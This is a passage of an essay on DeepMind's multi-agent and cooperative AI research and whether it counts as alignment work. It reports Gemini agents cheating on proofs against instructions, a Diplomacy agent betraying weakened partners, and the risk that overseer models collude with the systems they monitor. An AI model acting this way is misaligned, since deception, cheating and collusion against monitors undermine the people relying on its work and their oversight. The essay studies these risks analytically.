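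Staff can also remain while their team's work stops. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 named authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had left. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had given most of the original authors new assignments within a year, many related to Gemini. If something similar happened to the 2022 multi-agent team, a count of who stayed would not show it.

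### What continued, and in what form

Some ideas outlasted the projects that produced them. Google DeepMind researchers still use policy-space response oracles, OpenSpiel and equilibrium ratings, and the study of social dilemmas continues in Concordia. Self-play is central to Whiteson's plans. But none of the laboratory's work from 2025 and 2026 described so far trains a large league of agents to master a single game the way AlphaStar did.

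Leibo's group still asks how people come to cooperate and follow norms, but it now starts with language models instead of agents that learn from rewards. Leibo and colleagues now argue against models in which people maximise a reward. Their examples of such models include the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues and the norm-learning agents of Vinitsky and colleagues. Leibo co-wrote the Hughes paper, and Koster co-wrote the Vinitsky paper.

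### Why some work lasted

Moving to language models is the explanation that fits the most cases. Concordia's agents run on them, AlphaEvolve uses one to rewrite game-solving algorithms, and SIMA 2 is a Gemini model. The rating methods of Marris and colleagues apply to any game, but the researchers also demonstrated them on language models. These cases show how researchers adapted, but they are not evidence that managers would otherwise have stopped the work. Whiteson's plan is a partial exception because it emphasises self-play and agents that can go beyond a fixed dataset.

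There is direct evidence that this research is useful for evaluation. Google's Game Arena ranked models at Werewolf with a method based on the work of Liu and colleagues. The benefit was modest, because Elo ratings put the eight models in the same order. There is much less evidence that the research is useful in post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a language model after its initial training on text. Munos and colleagues showed that Nash learning can be used for this, but no public evidence shows that Gemini's developers adopted it.

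**Low computing needs** might have protected the game theorists when Gemini needed most of the chips. Lanctot, Hennes and their co-authors tested their 2026 algorithms on games small enough for a computer to go through every possible line of play. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, they calculated each best response exactly instead of training a neural network for it. Training AlphaStar took far more computing power. Without budget figures, though, this explanation is only an inference, and there is evidence against it. Genie and SIMA 2 rely on very large models, and the 2026 job advert mentions "massive TPU pods".

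Applied projects could have won the team allies elsewhere. The team had outlined an assistant for football coaches in its 2022 overview, and researchers including Tuyls went on to build TacticAI with Liverpool FC. TacticAI analyses corner kicks and recommends tactics for them. Corners suit game theory because play stops and both sides can arrange their players before the kick. According to imec, the results appeared in *Nature Communications*. TacticAI shows that the team could turn an idea into a tool for a professional club, but Tuyls left anyway, and no public evidence connects the project to the survival of any group.

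**Demand created by agent products** has some support in Google DeepMind's own statements. When it announced its funding call in June 2026, Google DeepMind said that it had spent a decade on individual models and that a new era was beginning. The money is for researchers worldwide, so the call is better evidence of interest in the subject than of support for the internal teams. The job advert is stronger evidence of that support, because its preferred qualifications include knowledge of game theory and experience designing the software that lets a language model act as an agent.

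These explanations overlap. The work on a swarm of mathematical agents, for example, used Gemini, tested a kind of system that companies want to sell, and produced a result about cooperation. Such a project can appeal to product teams and safety researchers for different reasons, and nobody outside Google can tell which of those reasons mattered when the company assigned staff and chips.

### The case for and against the product turn

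Google had strong reasons to change. Most of its revenue came from search advertising, and chatbots gave people another way to find information. DeepMind also depended on Google for the computing power to run its large experiments. Jayakumar described the low morale of 2023 but thought the change was right. Smith quotes him as saying he would be "more worried" if the laboratory had kept its main focus on open-ended research.

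Researchers who stayed also benefited from Gemini, because language-model agents can propose rules and give reasons for punishing somebody, which the agents in Harvest could not do. Groups such as Leibo's could hardly have trained models of this quality on their own. Products also make questions about groups of agents practical, since customers will send agents to deal with other people's agents whether or not anyone has studied the results.

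The main argument against the turn away from basic research is that such research often becomes useful in ways its funders didn't expect. Smith reported in 2023 that Gemini would draw on problem-solving techniques from AlphaGo, which was built to play a board game. In the same year, Linke said that the impact of reinforcement learning was only beginning to show, just as Google closed its Edmonton laboratory, which specialised in it. Google DeepMind has since had to advertise externally for a leader in multi-agent learning, and the advert lists several skills that people in Edmonton had.

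The turn to products also changed the work people had joined to do. A former engineer told Nolan that anyone who arrived before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Current and former staff also cited salaries at rival companies, shares in companies about to go public, burnout and Google's contract with the Pentagon as reasons for leaving.

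Despite the focus on products, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates by August 2026. Engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding while it defended its search business and competed with ChatGPT. If they are right, the company chose the wrong product goal, and the delays are weak evidence either way about how much basic research it should have kept.

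## Whether this research counts as alignment work

Google's staffing decisions show which research the company wanted, but not whether that research makes AI safer. Whether it counts as alignment work depends partly on what people mean by alignment. Suppose thousands of people send AI agents to buy tickets for the same concert. The agents could fail in three ways.

| What people want from the agents | How they could fail |
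| --- | --- |
| **Alignment:** a system does what its user or developer intends | An agent buys tickets for the wrong night. |
| **Cooperation:** many systems and people reach outcomes that are good for all of them | Every agent obeys its user, but together they crash the website and nobody gets a ticket. |
| **Appropriateness:** a system behaves in ways that its community accepts | An agent gets a seat by falsely claiming that its user is disabled. |

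Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that the narrow meaning of "alignment" in the first row has become dominant, but that other writers also expect an aligned system to do what is good.

Most of DeepMind's multi-agent research isn't alignment work in the narrow sense, and some of the researchers have said so. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which had seven DeepMind researchers among its eight authors, defined cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare, and placed alignment "largely outside" the field. Alignment researchers try to give a machine the preferences its user wants it to have, whereas cooperation researchers take the preferences of people and machines as given and look for ways they can do better together. A person and a perfectly aligned assistant want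 the same thing, so they have no conflict with each other to resolve, though they may still have conflicts with everyone else.

### The case for cooperation research

Dafoe and colleagues argued that AI researchers had neglected those conflicts. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four possible outcomes, and the great majority give the players some common interest. Yet 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. The citation count is rough because it relied on keywords, and a list of possible games doesn't show how often each kind occurs in real life. Still, the criticism applied to some of DeepMind's own best-known work, including its programs for Go and StarCraft.

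The programme covers four things that cooperation may need: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. A self-driving car that has to cross several busy lanes must understand what other drivers are trying to do and communicate its plan. Another driver may make room only if the car can commit to moving on instead of staying in that driver's lane. All drivers might benefit from an institution such as congestion pricing. DeepMind's experiments with contracts in Diplomacy and with rules for sharing money fit this programme closely.

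Dafoe, Graepel and others took the idea to a wider scientific audience in 2021 with a comment in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: Machines must learn to find common ground". In 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published Hammond and colleagues' work as its first technical report. Seven of the 44 authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation, including Leibo and Edward Hughes. The report sorts failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

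- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two cars on a narrow road keep to different sides and crash.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues also identify seven conditions that can lead to these failures. The conditions include private information, feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other, and difficulty making credible promises.

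Miscoordination and conflict can occur even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its user, but collusion can undermine alignment itself. Many plans for controlling a powerful model use a second model to check its work, and the check fails if the two models cooperate against the people relying on it. So even a developer who cares only about alignment in the narrow sense needs to know when models will cooperate. K. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has proposed building AI from many specialised services, has argued that developers can easily prevent collusion by, for example, restricting the models' communication, training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few studies have tested how well safety plans withstand collusion.

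### Appropriateness and the patchwork quilt

Leibo's group went further and questioned whether alignment is the right goal. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues start from the fact that what counts as good behaviour depends on the setting. An AI that helps write comedy may swear, but one that teaches small children should not. Communities maintain these standards by showing approval or disapproval, and the standards change over time. Leibo and colleagues therefore want many AI systems that communities can customise, instead of a single system that always talks like a corporate customer service representative.

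Leibo and colleagues also reject the idea that alignment requires finding values everyone shares. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. The proposal assumes that many moral disagreements would disappear under better conditions. Leibo and colleagues cite both this proposal and the Habermas Machine as examples of this thinking, although Raphael Koster co-wrote both the Habermas Machine paper and theirs.

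Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Without the axiom, the paper describes society as a patchwork quilt of communities that continue to disagree, stitched together by courts, legislatures and customs. AI developers would then ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. The paper recommends fitting AI to its context, letting communities customise it, adapting it continually and dividing authority over it among many centres. It includes a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and not Google DeepMind's.

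A system that merely fits in could help preserve an injustice, because communities can have terrible norms. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate. Their theory explains how norms hold a society together, but it isn't enough to determine which norms deserve support.

Leibo and colleagues' claim that language models have made older fears about alignment unrealistic is also questionable. In 2016, safety researchers imagined a cleaning robot that needs to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and they expected it to be hard to write a reward that captured such common sense. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model can already distinguish the two, and that its user can simply tell it to behave like a human janitor.

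But a model can understand an instruction without following it. The Gemini agents that cheated on mathematical proofs had explicit instructions not to. Developers also now train language models further with reinforcement learning, which brings back the problem of badly chosen rewards. The 2025 paper partly allows for this, since it accepts that some misalignment will remain whatever developers do and examines how society can keep it from causing violent conflict. On that reading, appropriateness adds to alignment research but doesn't replace it.

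### Critch's low score for multi-agent learning

Andrew Critch, who studies how AI could cause human extinction, agrees that aligning single systems isn't enough but doubts that multi-agent reinforcement learning helps much. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, an essay from November 2020, Critch scored ten research areas on helpfulness, educational value and neglect. "Helpfulness" means how much new work in the area would help prevent catastrophes as bad as extinction, and "educational value" means how much researchers learn about such risks by working in it. The table gives these two scores for six of the areas.

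| Research area | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Educational value (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 4 |
| Agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents | 3 | 8 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 |
| Making models' reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 |

Critch expected companies to use multi-agent reinforcement learning mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that could endanger society. Critch thought the most helpful projects would get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since conflicts between fleets could harm people nearby. But Critch warned that even this work might help machines cooperate at the expense of people, who could gradually lose influence to machines that cooperate better and faster. The score for education is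 higher because such experiments clearly show how hard it is to get groups of agents to behave well.

Critch's scores don't justify dismissing all of DeepMind's multi-agent work. Critch gave computational social choice a 7 and counts mechanism design as part of it, so Democratic AI and the Habermas Machine are closer to an area Critch favoured than to the agents in Harvest. Critch also calls the scores "entirely subjective", and they predate the wide use of language-model agents.

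### Whether to align single systems first

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, challenged Critch in the comments on the essay. Christiano argued that if developers can align a single AI system, existing institutions offer an obvious way to handle many. Firms and governments could use aligned AI as individuals do, and AI systems representing different people could deal with each other through markets and democracies. Christiano added that improving those institutions is important, but computer scientists may not be the best people to do it.

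Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier, and could make it less stable. An AI system has to fit into society as well as serve its user, so others should be able to see what it is doing and whether it is fair. Otherwise, people may fight over it.

The recent studies of agent teams offer some support to both of them. Giving the agents a team lead, clear priorities or written safety requirements often improved results. These are ordinary management methods, so the improvement is what one would expect if Christiano's argument is right. But separate agents that served their own users usually did worse than a shared coordinator, even when they ran on the same model.

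Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, wrote that the choice of priorities depends on how fast each kind of research would advance without extra effort and how hard each problem is. It also matters whether cooperation research can make progress before alignment is solved. The 2017 experiments on social dilemmas suggest that some of it can, because they used agents with simple, known rewards, though the findings may not apply to language models.

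### Better strategists and different machines

Research on cooperation can also make AI more dangerous, a problem Dafoe and colleagues discuss in a section of their 2020 paper. An agent that understands what others want can find their weaknesses. Learning to recognise honest messages helps an agent send convincing lies, and an agent that can make credible promises can make credible threats. In DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments, an agent learned to keep its agreements until its partners were too weak to punish a betrayal. Researchers need to study such agents to design defences against them, but in doing so they also learn how to build them.

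These skills are hard to separate because cooperation often depends on punishment, and competition between groups can drive cooperation within them. Hammond and colleagues suggest that development standards could warn against training in multi-agent settings if it makes certain risks worse, especially where the setting rewards deception. Such a standard might restrict methods that some of them helped develop.

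A different objection is that agents trained on game rewards are too unlike language models to reveal much about them. Leibo and colleagues made a version of this point in 2024, arguing that today's most powerful systems came from imitating human language, not from reinforcement learning. The objection is strong against direct comparisons, since the number of shots a tiny network fires in Gathering can't predict how Gemini will behave in a negotiation.

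This objection is weaker against lessons about how agents learn. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually start with a language model and then train it with reinforcement learning, which reinforces what worked in the past. If several such models learn together, each faces partners whose behaviour keeps changing, just as independent learners do in simple games. The paper describes reliable learning in mixed-motive settings as an "unsolved challenge".

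### Google DeepMind's safety plan

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a detailed plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm.
- **Misalignment:** a system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
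- **Mistakes:** a system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and fixing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it.

Google DeepMind's technical safety plan covers misuse and misalignment but not structural risks. Shah and colleagues explain that each structural risk may need its own solution, and that many require new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. They class most failures of alignment among many people and many AI systems as structural. By this classification, much of the work on cooperation falls outside the plan. Shah and colleagues mention Concordia in a section on the benefits of advanced AI, as a tool for studying things like markets, misinformation and policy.

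People who knew the multi-agent research well helped write the technical plan. Allan Dafoe was the first author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and Sébastien Krier co-wrote the quilt paper published the month after the plan. Leaving the problem out of one plan also doesn't mean that Google DeepMind ignores it. In June 2026, the company helped launch a fund for multi-agent safety research.

The boundary between misalignment and structural risk is less clear when many agents run on one model. Retraining Gemini could have changed all 100 agents in the cheating study at once, so the plan's definition of misalignment seems to cover the cheating, even though competition for credit helped it spread. The plan also relies on AI systems to help oversee more capable ones. If an overseer might collude with the system it oversees, their interaction becomes part of the misalignment problem that the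 plan addresses.

### Agents that predict themselves

Copies of one model may cooperate because each expects the others to reason the same way it does. Meulemans and colleagues' framework formalizes this idea and is the closest link between the multi-agent research and agent foundations. Most of its 13 authors work in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team. The only one from Google DeepMind is Marcus Hutter, who in 2000 introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power.

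An AIXI-style agent considers a huge range of possible environments. Given its history h and an action a, it predicts the next observation and reward, e, by averaging the predictions of every environment ν:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a)

The weight w is how strongly the agent believes that it is in a given environment. Simple environments start with more weight, and any environment that predicts well gains weight. An environment can contain other agents that are still learning, so the method doesn't assume that the world stays the same.

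AIXI treats itself as separate from the world it predicts. An embedded agent instead considers whole universes that include itself, and predicts its own actions along with everything else. It can then use its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose it believes that the copy will make the same choice with probability q. With the prison terms used earlier, its expected sentences in years are:

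- Staying silent: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q
- Testifying: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q

Staying silent gives the shorter expected sentence whenever q is above 3/4. For an exact copy, q is 1, so silence means one year and testifying means two. Treating an action as evidence about the world in this way is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory considers only the effects of an action. The agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so on the causal view testifying always saves a year, and both copies serve two years.

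Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium as a stable pattern of behaviour in which agents take such similarities between them into account. In the subjective version, each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs about those similarities. They prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective equilibrium if each one starts with some belief in the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth.

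A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when agents predict each other. If one agent adds its partner's policy to the possibilities it considers, its own best policy may change. The partner must then consider that new policy, which may change the partner's policy too, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a predictor exists that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. This predictor is an alternative to reflective oracles, an earlier mathematical tool for the same problem.

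The theory doesn't guarantee cooperation, since an agent that puts q at 0.6 will testify. It also describes idealised agents and doesn't show that today's language models reason this way. But companies already run many copies of one model together, so how copies treat each other matters in practice. Two assistants that recognise their similarity might avoid a damaging conflict between their users. By the same reasoning, a model asked to check a copy's work might overlook faults because it expects the same leniency in return.

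### What reached deployed models

The case for calling this research alignment work would be stronger if developers used its results to train or test the models they release, but there is limited public evidence that they do.

| Research | Use with language models |
| --- | --- |
| Equilibrium ratings | Google's Game Arena ranked released models at Werewolf with a related method |
| Tests with unfamiliar partners | the Concordia contest used them to compare agents built on one small model |
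| Nash learning from human feedback | researchers have trained language models with it, but no public evidence shows that Gemini's developers adopted it |
| Contracts and sanctions | similar ideas appear in proposals for agent markets, which nobody has tested at scale |
| Social dilemmas and shared resources | researchers used the ideas to interpret cheating among Gemini agents |
| Embedded agents | theory only |

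The Werewolf ranking is the clearest case of adoption, but it measures how well models play a game, not whether they do what people intend. The Concordia contest came closer to measuring cooperation, though it scored agents on their own results. Much of the remaining influence is on how researchers describe problems. For example, the swarm study treated its library of proofs as a commons.

Social choice theory bears more directly on how deployed models are trained. Hammond and colleagues cite Siththaranjan and others, who showed in 2024 that the standard way of training a model on many people's preferences amounts to a Borda count. Developers who use this method are therefore applying a voting rule, whether or not they meant to. A Borda count can pass over an option that would beat every other one head to head, and adding copies of an option can change its result. Nash learning is an alternative,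 but the finding matters even to developers who never use Nash learning, because it identifies a weakness in the standard method.

Newer safety research cites work from the cooperative AI programme. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of collusion in groups of AI agents, cites the multi-agent risks report. Srinivasan and colleagues cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the *Nature* comment and the same report in their study of AI teams. But these citations don't show that the newer studies took their methods from the earlier work, and Srinivasan and colleagues' main explanation for unsafe teams, diffusion of responsibility, comes from social psychology.
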